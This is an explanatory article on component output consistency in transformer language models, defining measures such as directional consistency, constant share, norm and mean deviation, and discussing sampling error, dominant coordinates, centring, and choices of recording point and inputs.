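# Component output consistency: measuring whether part of a neural network writes the same direction for every input

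## What a component writes, and what it means for the output to be constant

Component output consistency is the degree to which one part of a neural network produces the same output for every input. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes, based on its weights and internal values. It applies mainly to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current large language models. Each of a transformer's many parts computes a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Some parts produce vectors that vary widely from one text to the next, while others produce vectors that hardly change. A vector that never changes carries no information about the text, but removing it may still make the model perform much worse, so such parts are hard to interpret.

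### The residual stream and its components

A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. It then keeps one running vector for every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any point in the model, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small, simple neural network). Each layer reads from the stream, meaning it computes something from it, and writes to the stream by adding the result back in. Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can remove a vector that an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

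An attention layer carries information from one token position to another, through several attention heads that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

The sum runs over position i and every position before it. Here xⱼ is the stream vector at position j, W_OV is a matrix fixed by training, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to one, determine how much each position counts. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the text, so a head writes the same thing every time only if any changes in them cancel in the sum or are removed by the matrix. This can happen when nearly all the weight falls on a single token, usually the first, whose content matters little (an attention sink). Textbooks usually describe the heads' results as being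 stacked and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, which is why it makes sense to speak of the output of a single head.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the stream and multiplies a fixed vector by that number. The layer's output is the sum of these products.

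Most models normalise the vector each layer reads. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, leaves out the subtraction. Both methods then multiply each coordinate by a learned scaling factor. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

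*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls anything that adds its output to the residual stream a component. This includes attention layers, attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons, and the paper also counts the embedding for simplicity. Some components contain others, so a finding at one level may not hold at another. An attention layer writes a constant if all its heads do, but it can also write a constant while its heads vary, provided that their variations cancel.

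Not every model simply adds its components' outputs together. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compare ordinary residual addition, where every output has a fixed weight of one, with two newer designs. Hyper-Connections keep several residual streams in parallel. Attention Residuals replace the sum with a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and the weights depend on the content. In a model with Attention Residuals, a component could compute the same vector for every input, and later layers would still receive more of it on one text than on another.

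### A mean plus a part that varies

Let x stand for an input together with a position in it, and f(x) for the vector that a component adds there. One can always write

f(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average output over some stated set of inputs and positions, and δ(x) is whatever is left. If a component writes (10, 1) on half the inputs and (10, −1) on the other half, then μ is (10, 0) and δ(x) is (0, 1) or (0, −1). The split assumes nothing about the component, and δ(x) averages to zero by construction. It does depend on the chosen set, so a component may look constant on English prose and turn out to vary on computer code.

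If δ(x) is zero for every x, the component is a bias: a fixed vector that the model adds regardless of the input. Engineers put biases into networks on purpose, as trainable constants, and the two are interchangeable. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that holding a neuron at a constant value amounts to deleting the neuron and adjusting the biases of the next layer. The reason is simple arithmetic. The next layer multiplies the neuron's value by a weight and adds its own bias, and a constant times a weight is one more constant. (In a transformer a normalisation step usually stands in between, and the replacement vector has to go into the residual stream instead.)

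A bias carries no information about the input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) bases its notion of total ablation on this property. Total ablation requires replacing a component's output with a value that is statistically independent of the input. Any constant meets this condition, so a component with δ = 0 already meets it in the unmodified model.

A constant output can still affect the rest of the model's computation. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on sentences where the model has to name the correct one of two people. They replaced components' outputs with several kinds of constants. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the best constant they found did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the component's own mean output. None of these constants carries information about the sentence, so the differences in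 damage must come from how they affect later computation, for instance by making later layers behave as though the input had been different. Li and Janson call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the input.

Biases at the end of the model are a simpler case. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied the step that turns the final state into word scores in BERT and GPT-2 models. They found that the biases in this step are a large part of why the predictions reflect how often each word occurs in ordinary text. A constant can encode these frequencies because they don't depend on the prompt.

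A constant can also affect different inputs differently. Suppose a neuron in a later layer is active only when the number it receives is above zero, and an earlier component always adds 1 to that number. An input that would have given −0.5 now switches the neuron on, but one that would have given −3 still leaves it off. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) make the same point about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They trained a single vector per layer, which the model adds to the stream at every position of every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to the weights and can therefore treat each input differently, reached 0.745.

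Gröger and colleagues also split what LoRA adds to a model into a mean and a remainder, as above. On the tasks, the mean accounted for 89% of the average squared length and the remainder for 11%. When they subtracted the mean, LoRA still kept 61% of its gain, and it kept more when they removed the mean in two other ways. These experiments tested fine-tuning updates, so the percentages do not apply to the heads or MLP layers of an untouched model, but there too a small δ(x) can matter more than its length suggests.

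The size of μ seems to differ between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports mean activations of around a ten-thousandth or less in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, while those in GPT-2 are often clearly different from zero. But each mean covers all units in all layers, so positive constants in some units could have cancelled negative ones in others. The near-zero means are therefore weak evidence that individual components in the newer models write no constant.

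### How much, how far from the mean, how steady in direction

There is no standard measure of output consistency and no agreed threshold for calling a component constant. Three numbers cover most of what is useful to know. The norm is the length of the output vector, so it measures how much the component writes. The mean deviation is the average distance of the outputs from μ. Directional consistency measures how closely the outputs point the same way, regardless of their length, and equals 1 when they all share one direction. A component can score high on any one of these and low on another. A few imaginary components that write into a two-dimensional stream illustrate the combinations.

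A component might write (100, 3) on some inputs and (100, −3) on others. Its output is large and steady, and for many purposes it is a bias. It also affects normalisation, because a long vector in the residual stream increases the number the model divides by, which shrinks everything else that later layers read. Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, a small open model, when they replaced one head's output with zero on the tokens where that head most raised the score of the correct next token. The final divisor fell on every one of those tokens, which scaled up the contributions of all the other components. The 3 is small beside 100, but it could still matter, because it may be larger than the entire output of another component whose every change carries information.

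A component that writes (0.1, 0) for nearly every input is just as consistent in direction, but its output is so small that it probably doesn't matter, at least on those inputs. This is why it helps to report the norm alongside any measure of direction.

When the outputs are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (−70, −70), their mean is (10, 10). This is small compared with the outputs, so almost all of each output is δ(x), its deviation from the mean. Most people imagine that a component processing text produces large and variable output like this.

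Directional consistency is most misleading when a component's output changes only in length. A component that writes (1, 0) on one input and (100, 0) on the next has a directional consistency of 1, but its output is far from constant, and the length can carry a good deal of information about the input to later layers. Every MLP neuron behaves this way. It multiplies one fixed vector by an activation that varies with the input, so the direction stays the same (or flips, if the activation changes sign), and all of the information is in the output's length and sign.

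Attention heads can come close to the same behaviour. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a first-layer head in a small model trained on number sequences. The head's W_OV matrix appears to write along a single direction, and the paper concludes that the head effectively acts as a bias. The matrix alone doesn't show this, because the output could still vary in size along that direction depending on the input. The paper's mean ablation test is better evidence, since replacing the head's output with its average raised the model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

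A component can write a steady direction without having learned it. Gröger and colleagues found that a LoRA with random weights still pushed inputs from the 17 tasks in much the same direction. Its outputs had an average cosine of 0.84 with their own mean, where 1 is perfect alignment, compared with 0.91 for the trained LoRAs. This is presumably because the stream vectors it multiplied already had a lot in common.

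### Other properties that go by the same name

Interpretability researchers also describe attention heads as stable, usually meaning that they are similar across training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained the same architectures repeatedly from different random starting weights, 50 times for the smaller models and 5 times for GPT-2-small. They matched each head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth.

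This compares where heads attend in several models, whereas output consistency concerns what a component of one model writes on several inputs. A head that always attends to the preceding token could appear in every run and still write something different at every position. Conversely, two runs might each contain a head with a constant output, but the two constants might point in unrelated directions. This difference would not be a problem because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that act on it, doesn't change what the model does.

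Outside interpretability, "consistency" mostly refers to a model's answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded versions of the same questions. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but the verdict changed between versions for up to 23% of questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a comparable result for multiple-choice questions, with models on average choosing the same answer across all six wordings for about 70–85% of them. Consistent answers of this kind are desirable, but constant output from a component is neither good nor bad in itself. A model in which every component, including the embedding, wrote a constant would be perfectly consistent because it would give the same answer to every question.

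Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use "consistent" in another way. A circuit is the set of components responsible for a behaviour, and they call circuits consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task. By one of their two scoring methods, in the median combination of model and task, 88.6% of an example's circuit consisted of heads and MLP layers that recurred in at least half of the examples. This recurrence does not imply that the components write the same vector each time. Both methods score a component by the difference between its outputs on a prompt and on an altered version of that prompt, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the answer depends on that output. If a component has δ = 0, that difference is zero, and so is its score.

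## Computing consistency, mean deviation and norm

Suppose a researcher runs a model on some texts and records what one component adds to the residual stream each time. This gives n vectors, f₁ to fₙ, each with d coordinates. Every number below depends on which texts and positions are included. Directional consistency, norm and mean deviation are all simple averages over these vectors. Each omits some information about the vectors, and a small sample or a few very large coordinates can distort it.

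### Direction

To measure direction alone, divide each output by its own length, which gives a unit vector uᵢ = fᵢ / |fᵢ|, and average the results:

ū = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Directional consistency is the length of the average unit vector, R = |ū|. R is 1 if all outputs point the same way, and smaller if they point in different directions, because the unit vectors then partly cancel. Outputs of exactly zero have no direction, so one has to leave them out and report how many there were.

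Statisticians call R the mean resultant length and use it for data such as wind directions. *Compositional Periodic Spline Approximation for Circular Density Data in Bayes Spaces* (2026) applies it to winds at a Czech airport and gives √(2(1 − R)) as an approximate typical angle, in radians, for directions that lie close together. In any number of dimensions, 2(1 − R) is the average squared distance between the unit vectors and their mean direction, ū/R, as Beran (2025) shows in *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres*. Converting to an angle helps because values of R near 1 are hard to judge by eye. An R of 0.995 corresponds to a typical angle of about 6 degrees, and an R of 0.9 to about 26 degrees.

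Papers on language models report cosines more often than R. The cosine between an output and the mean direction is uᵢ · ū/R, and its average over all outputs is ū · ū/R, which equals R. Some papers use the cosine with the mean output μ instead. That average can't exceed R, and it is lower when long outputs pull μ away from the direction of ū. The outputs of Gröger and colleagues' trained LoRAs had an average cosine of 0.91 with their own mean, so their R would be at least 0.91.

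The other common measure is the average cosine over all pairs of different outputs, C. To relate it to R, write out the squared length of the sum of the unit vectors:

n²R² = Σᵢ uᵢ · uᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ · uⱼ = n + n(n − 1)C

The first sum contains n dot products of a unit vector with itself, each equal to 1. The second contains the n(n − 1) products of different vectors, whose average is C. Rearranging gives

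C = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1)

With many outputs, C is almost exactly R², so an average pairwise cosine (C) of 0.81 corresponds to a directional consistency (R) of 0.9. Results from papers that use different measures have to be converted before they can be compared. The formula also makes C faster to compute, because R takes one pass over the data, while a thousand outputs form nearly half a million pairs.

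Still, the full set of pairwise cosines can show structure that an average removes. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) computes the cosine between a single attention head's outputs at every pair of tokens in a text. Many of the resulting matrices have a visible structure. Heads tend to produce more similar outputs for tokens within one sentence than for tokens in different sentences, and one head in layer 11 picks out identical tokens across the whole text. If a component switches between two fixed vectors, writing (1, 0) on half the inputs and (0, 1) on the other half, R is 0.71 and C is about 0.5, although every pair of outputs has a cosine of 0 or 1. A component that adds fresh noise to one fixed vector on every input could have the same R.

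### Length

The mean output is μ = (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n, and each output deviates from it by δᵢ = fᵢ − μ. Expanding the squared length of one output gives

|fᵢ|² = |μ|² + 2μ · δᵢ + |δᵢ|²

The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears when one averages over all outputs:

average |f|² = |μ|² + average |δ|²

This splits the average squared norm into a constant part and a varying part with nothing left over. The constant share, S, is the first part as a fraction of the whole:

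S = |μ|² / average |f|²

The constant share runs from 0, when the outputs average to zero, to 1, when they are all identical. Gröger and colleagues found a constant share of 89% for LoRA.

If every output has the same length L, then fᵢ = Luᵢ and μ = Lū. The squared length of the mean is L²R², the average squared norm is L², and S = R². When lengths vary, the two can differ a great deal, and it helps to write the constant share as a product:

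S = (|μ| / average |f|)² × (average |f|)² / average |f|²

The fraction inside the first bracket is a version of R that gives long outputs more weight, and it falls below 1 only if the outputs differ in direction. The second factor depends only on the outputs' lengths and is below 1 only when those lengths differ. When the constant share is low, comparing the two factors shows whether variation in direction or in length is responsible.

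Multiplying all outputs by the same number leaves R and S unchanged, so neither measures how large the component's outputs are. The average norm measures this, and the mean deviation (the average of |δᵢ|) measures their variation in the same units. Computing the mean deviation requires a second pass over the data, because μ has to be known first. The average squared deviation needs only one pass, because it equals the average squared norm minus |μ|².

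This measurement is more sensitive to numerical precision than most. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 64 and 128 are spaced 0.5 apart. A component that writes values between 99.9 and 100.1 would look constant in that format, so it is safer to run the model and compute the sums in 32-bit precision.

### Three examples

The table gives all four numbers for three small sets of outputs, with the first set repeated at a hundredth of its size.

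| Outputs | R | Constant share | Average norm | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.995 | 0.990 | 10.05 | 1.00 |
| The same, divided by 100 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) and (9, 0) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Ninety-nine of (1, 0) and one of (0, 10) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.20 |

In the first set both outputs have length √101. Their unit vectors average to (10/√101, 0), so R is 0.995. The constant share is 100/101, or 0.990, which equals R² as expected. Dividing the outputs by 100 shrinks the norm but leaves R and the constant share unchanged. The norm alone doesn't measure consistency, because a vector of length 10 that pointed in a new direction each time would have nearly the same average norm as the first set. The mean deviation has to be compared with the size of the mean, because a deviation of 1 is small next to a mean of 10 and large next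 to a mean of 0.1.

The outputs (1, 0) and (9, 0) point in the same direction. Their mean is (5, 0), with squared length 25, and their average squared norm is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so the constant share is 25/41, or about 61%. The other 39% comes from their difference in length.

In the last set, ninety-nine of the hundred outputs are identical, so R is high. But the single output (0, 10) has a squared length of 100, more than the other ninety-nine combined, and it lowers the constant share to 0.50. That number alone would make the component look only half constant, even though it writes the same vector 99% of the time. The two factors of S are 0.83 and 0.60, so the rare output differs in both direction and length. The mean deviation is only 0.20, while the average squared deviation is 1.00, because squaring gives far more weight to one distant output. Whether the component counts as nearly constant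 depends on how much that one input in a hundred matters. A histogram of the norms would reveal the rare output.

R and S cannot distinguish a component that writes (5, 0) on half the inputs and (−5, 0) on the other half from one whose outputs are scattered in every direction, because both measures are zero in each case. An MLP neuron whose activation takes both signs also writes in two opposite directions. Beran's methods for axes (lines without a preferred end) handle this by finding the line that maximizes the average squared cosine between the outputs and the line. The maximum is the largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ, and it equals 1 whenever all outputs lie along one line, whatever their signs. It is never smaller than R², so a large gap between the two means that the outputs share a line but not a direction.

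### Sampling error

Random unit vectors never cancel completely in a finite sample, so R is above zero even for a component with no preferred direction. If the directions are independent and average to zero, the expected dot product of two different unit vectors is zero. Only the n self-products in the expansion of n²R² above remain, so n²R² averages n, and R² averages 1/n. This average does not depend on the number of coordinates. By chance, R will be around 0.32 with 10 outputs, 0.10 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

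The dimension d does affect how much R² varies around its average of 1/n. The Rayleigh test, the classical test of whether directions are uniformly random, uses the statistic dnR². In *On high-dimensional sign tests*, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2013) give its mean as d and its variance as 2d for random directions. They also prove that the usual approximation to its distribution still holds when n and d are both large, however the two grow relative to each other. Dividing by dn gives R² a standard deviation of about √(2/d)/n. For 100 random vectors with 768 coordinates, the width of GPT-2-small, R² would average 0.0100 with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so R would usually fall between about 0.095 and 0.105. A formal test compares dnR² with a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which worked better than a normal approximation in Paindaveine and Verdebout's simulations,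 even when d was fairly large.

For attention heads, d should be smaller. A head's output can vary only within as many dimensions as the head has internally, which is 64 in GPT-2-small, and its outputs are rarely spread evenly across them. The average is still 1/n, but the spread is at least √(2/64)/n, about three and a half times as wide as with d = 768.

In practice, a significant result doesn't show that a component is near-constant. If those 100 outputs with 768 coordinates gave an R of 0.12, that would be more than eight standard deviations above chance. But if the outputs had equal length, the constant share would be only about 1%, far too little to call the component near-constant. *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (2015) shows that the Rayleigh test is very good at detecting a weak preference for one direction. *Detecting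 non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (2025) points out that the test fails completely when outputs share a line but flip sign, however strong the pattern. The Bingham test, which detects a shared axis, is a better choice for such outputs.

Reporting C instead of R² corrects for the floor, because for independent outputs C is an unbiased estimate of the value R² would take with unlimited data. Neuroscientists use this correction when they test whether a neuron fires at a steady phase of a brain rhythm. Each spike's phase is a direction in the plane, and the "phase-locking value" is the R of those directions. *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization* gives the formula for C, (nR² − 1)/(n − 1), as the unbiased estimator of the squared phase-locking value. *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous spiking activity* computes the same quantity by taking the dot products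 of all pairs, deleting the diagonal of the matrix and averaging the rest. The correction makes little difference when consistency is high. In recordings from two monkeys, *Effect of amplitude correlations on coherence in the local field potential* found that the corrected and uncorrected values were very similar except near zero.

Estimates are still noisy after the bias is removed. *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding* notes that pairwise estimates remain highly variable for neurons with few spikes, and *Striatal cholinergic interneuron membrane voltage tracks locomotor rhythms in mice* excluded neurons with fewer than ten spikes. The constant share S has the same floor, and the same correction, (nS − 1)/(n − 1), works for it.

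Beran describes how to put an interval on R with the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the data. Draw n outputs from the recorded set with replacement, compute R for this new set, and note how far it lies from the original R. After repeating this a few thousand times, find the distance that 95% of the resamples stay within. The original R plus or minus that distance is an approximate 95% interval. (Beran states the method for 2(1 − R), so his distances are twice as large.)

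The method assumes that the true R is not zero, and it breaks down near the floor. Resampling adds (1 − R²)/n to the average of R², on top of the inflation already in the data. For ten random directions with an R² of 0.10, the resampled values average 0.19, so an interval taken directly from the resamples would wrongly suggest consistency.

Beran also assumes that the outputs are independent, but outputs from the same text usually are not. If a component writes one vector throughout each text, and the vectors for different texts are unrelated, then ten texts of 100 tokens give 1,000 outputs but only ten independent directions. R is then around 0.32, and the correction with n = 1,000 barely changes it. The remedy is to resample whole texts instead of single positions, and to average C only over pairs of outputs from different texts.

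Resampling cannot reveal an output that is missing from the sample. If a component departs from its usual vector on 1% of inputs, a sample of 100 inputs will contain no exceptions 37% of the time. The constant share is especially sensitive to whether a rare, long output is drawn. In a resample of the last set in the table, the long output might appear zero times, once or twice, which gives a constant share of 1, 0.50 or 0.34, but an R of 1, 0.99 or 0.98. As Paindaveine and Verdebout note, methods that keep only directions are robust to observations of unusual size. This is a reason to trust R more when the sample is small, although R is stable because it gives the long output no extra weight.

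### A few large coordinates

A high R can come from a single coordinate rather than the whole vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this for cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 coordinates per token. Each coordinate contributes one term to the cosine, equal to the product of the two vectors' values at that coordinate divided by the product of their lengths, and the cosine is the sum of these terms. They averaged each coordinate's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99% or more of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

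These measurements concern hidden states (the whole vector at a token after a given layer), but the arithmetic is the same for one component's output. R² is the sum of the squared coordinates of ū, so coordinate k contributes the fraction ūₖ²/R². If a component always writes 100 in its first coordinate and randomly writes +1 or −1 in each of 767 others, its R is 0.96, almost entirely because of the first coordinate.

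The simplest check is to delete the coordinates with the largest contributions, rescale the shortened outputs to length 1, and compute R again. For the invented component, deleting one coordinate takes R down to the sampling floor. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top one, three and five coordinates and asked how well the remaining cosines predicted the original ones across token pairs. In the final layer of GPT-2 the proportion of variance explained was 0.82 after removing one coordinate and 0.23 after removing three, which is a good argument for trying more than one cut-off. (R itself doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but this check does, and it would miss a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates.)

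An alternative is to keep all the coordinates and rescale them. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Output consistency can't be measured after the subtraction, because it sets μ to zero. The division would make the original problem worse, because a nearly constant coordinate becomes enormous when divided by its standard deviation. For a constant coordinate, the standard deviation is zero and the division is undefined. Dividing each coordinate by its root mean square avoids both problems with the division. The constant share of the rescaled outputs is then the ratio of μₖ² to the average of fₖ² over inputs, averaged over coordinates. For the invented component it drops from 0.93 to 0.001, because only one coordinate in 768 is constant. However, coordinates to which the component barely writes now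 count as much as any other.

If R drops after either check, the original value is still correct, because the component does write a large constant, but that constant is confined to a few coordinates. Whether the model uses those coordinates has to be tested separately. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In XLNet and GPT-2, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had very little influence on the predictions. However, they zeroed each coordinate's scaling factor and offset in the normalisation step, so a large constant would still affect the divisor.

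### Subtracting the mean

Output consistency has to be computed without first subtracting the mean output, because subtracting it makes μ and the constant share zero for every component and every dataset. Subtracting the mean is right for comparing content, where researchers have long regarded a high average pairwise cosine as a problem. They call it anisotropy, meaning that the vectors all lie in a narrow cone, so any two tokens look similar, and they usually correct for it by subtracting the mean. For example, the outputs (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 before their mean is subtracted and −1 afterward, which reflects the only coordinate in which they differ.

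Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, reports the average cosine both raw and after centring. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here 196, and treats each one as a token. In the medium-sized model, ViT-B, the raw average cosine between patches of an image rose from 0.254 in the ninth of its twelve blocks to 0.686 in the last. With n = 196, a value of 0.686 corresponds to an R of about 0.83. After Krishna Kumar subtracted each image's mean, the average cosine was 0.011 in the ninth block and 0.005 in the last. The late rise in ViT-B therefore came from a growing common vector, and centring removed all of it. Krishna Kumar treats the raw values as a confounding baseline, which is reasonable for a study of how patches differ, but someone measuring consistency would want those raw values.

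Centred cosines are not evidence of variation either. If the centred vectors all have the same length, their unit vectors sum to zero and C is exactly −1/(n − 1), regardless of what the vectors represent. For 196 patches this is −0.005, and many of Krishna Kumar's centred values in early and middle layers are −0.004 or −0.005, close to the algebraic minimum. Positive values require unequal lengths. In the last set in the table, an extreme case, 99 of the centred outputs are short and identical, the other is long and points the opposite way, and their directional consistency is 0.98. The average of 0.111 in the last block of ViT-L, the largest model, must also involve some patches that lie farther from the image's mean than others.

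Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied training with 4-bit numbers in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. They had a practical reason to measure the mean, because values in a block share one scale in this format and a single extreme value can leave only a few coarse steps for the others. While training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, they tracked the length of the mean vector divided by the root mean square norm, which is the square root of the constant share. The paper calls this ratio R, but it differs from the R defined here because it depends on the vectors' lengths. The ratio generally rose during training, most clearly in early and middle layers. In the deepest layer, late in training, nearly all tokens had a positive cosine with the mean. Positive cosines alone don't show that the vectors are mostly constant, because a set of vectors could all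 have a cosine of 0.1 with their mean and still be mostly variation.

The mean also accounted for most of the extreme values. Among the largest 0.1% of entries in deep layers, the median squared share due to the mean reached about 95% late in training. Because these entries were selected for their size, this is weak evidence about typical entries. Cao and colleagues addressed the extreme values by splitting the vectors into mean and remainder and storing each separately in 4 bits, so both parts are kept. For Qwen3-0.6B, this cut the increase in training loss relative to 16-bit training from 2.70% to 1.19%. In a larger model, the increase fell less, from 1.03% to 0.81%.

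Neither set of measurements gives the consistency of a single component. Krishna Kumar compared hidden states within one image, and Cao and colleagues mostly examined the inputs to layers. The residual stream is a sum, so its mean is the mean embedding plus the mean outputs of all earlier components. A large mean in the stream therefore requires at least one of these means to be nonzero, but a single component that writes a huge constant could produce it while all the others vary freely. Constant components can also go undetected in the stream. If one always writes (50, 0) and another always writes (−50, 0), their outputs cancel.

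## Choosing the recording point, the inputs and the reference mean

Whether a component's output is constant depends on the inputs and on where in the model the output is recorded. The same attention head can have a directional consistency (R) of almost 1 in one recording and less than 0.5 in another. Anyone who reports R, a norm or a mean deviation should therefore state where they recorded the output, which texts and positions they used, and which mean they compared the outputs with.

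### Before or after the output projection

An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors in its own small space. A matrix called the output projection then maps the result into the residual stream, and a researcher can record the vector before or after this projection. Suppose the vector before the projection is (1, 3) on half the inputs and (1, −3) on the other half, so R is 0.32. If the projection shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its size, the head writes (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), and R rises to 0.96.

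Recording after the projection is better because only the projection's output reaches the rest of the model. Cosines measured before the projection are also partly arbitrary. Multiplying the matrix that produces a head's internal vectors by an invertible matrix, and the output projection by the inverse, can change the cosines between those vectors without changing the model's behavior.

Some models change the attention output further after the projection. GPT-2 adds a bias to the output of each attention layer. This bias belongs to no particular head, so it can make the layer look more consistent than its heads. Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 normalise the output of the whole attention layer before adding it to the stream. The divisor depends on all the heads, so a head whose projected output never changes can still write a longer vector on some inputs than on others.

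### One head or a whole layer

Recording a single attention head instead of its whole layer can reverse the result. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama-2-7B reassembles words that it receives in pieces. They split words that the model's tokenizer normally keeps whole into two pieces, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and recorded the output of the second attention layer (layer 1, counting from zero) at the second piece. The table gives the average cosine between these outputs for 6,254 pairs of words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", and for words with different first pieces.

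| Output recorded | Same first piece | Different first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention layer | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

An average pairwise cosine is close to R², so for words with different first pieces, R is about 0.86 for the whole layer and between 0.38 and 0.48 for the three heads. Someone who recorded only the layer might conclude that attention writes much the same vector for every word. The table also shows that the choice of inputs matters, since head 27 could be mistaken for a bias if it were measured only on words that share their first piece.

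The sum of a layer's heads can be steadier than a given head, either because a few other heads write a constant much larger than the variation, or because many heads share a small constant that adds up faster than their unrelated variation. Suppose each of the layer's 32 heads writes the same vector, with a squared length of 0.2, plus unrelated variation with an average squared length of 0.8. Each head's constant share is 0.2. In the sum, the squared length of the shared vector grows to 32² × 0.2, or about 205, while that of the variation grows only to 32 × 0.8, or about 26, on average. The layer's constant share is therefore about 0.89. Busigin and Pinter's figures fit either explanation.

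The three heads are not typical of the layer, because Busigin and Pinter chose them for the information they carry about the first piece. They identified them by activation patching, which means copying a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another. For words that share only their second piece, such as "poor" and "error", copying the layer's attention output moved the model's late internal state 53% of the way from one word toward the other. Copying the three heads alone moved it 39% of the way. So the varying part of a fairly consistent layer was enough to carry the model halfway to a different word. (Busigin and Pinter patched the heads before the output projection, and their table of cosines doesn't state on which side they measured them. Some of the gap between the layer and its heads could come from the recording point.)

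### Which positions

Researchers usually put the same start marker in front of every text. The marker can attend only to itself, so each component writes the same vector there in every text. Including this position can distort the measurements in either direction. Suppose a component writes (0, 100) at the start marker and (1, 0) at the other 511 positions of every text. Its output doesn't depend on the text, and its constant share is 1 without the first position. With the first position, the constant share falls to 0.05, although R is still 0.998. It is safer to leave the first position out and report it separately.

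Recording only the last token of each prompt carries the opposite risk. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, identified five heads in the early layers of GPT-2-small that pass on information about position. For a given current token, 90–99% of the variance in these heads' outputs lies in the directions that GPT-2 uses to encode position. One of the heads usually attends to the preceding token and copies that token's absolute position. If all prompts have the same length, that position is the same at every last token, so the head should look nearly constant, although it would not if recorded over all positions of ordinary text.

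### One task or several

Texts fall into groups, such as tasks or languages, and a component may write something constant within each group that differs between them. Let μ_g be the mean output over group g. The average squared norm then has three parts:

average |f|² = |μ|² + average |μ_g − μ|² + average |f − μ_g|²

Each average runs over all outputs. The first part is still the constant part over the whole dataset. The between-group part, average |μ_g − μ|², measures how far the group means lie from the overall mean. The within-group part, average |f − μ_g|², measures how much outputs vary within each group. The three parts add up exactly to the total, for the same reason as in the two-part split.

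Suppose a component writes (10, 1) or (10, −1) when the prompt asks for an antonym, and (1, 10) or (−1, 10) when it asks for a capital city. On antonym prompts alone, it has the constant share of 0.99 and the R of 0.995 calculated earlier, so it looks like a bias. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the overall mean is (5, 5), and the constant, between-group and within-group parts are 50, 50 and 1. The constant share drops to 0.50 and R to 0.70, and almost all of the variation depends on the task. A few prompts from a second task may not be enough to reveal this. If capitals make up only 5% of the dataset, the constant share is still 0.90.

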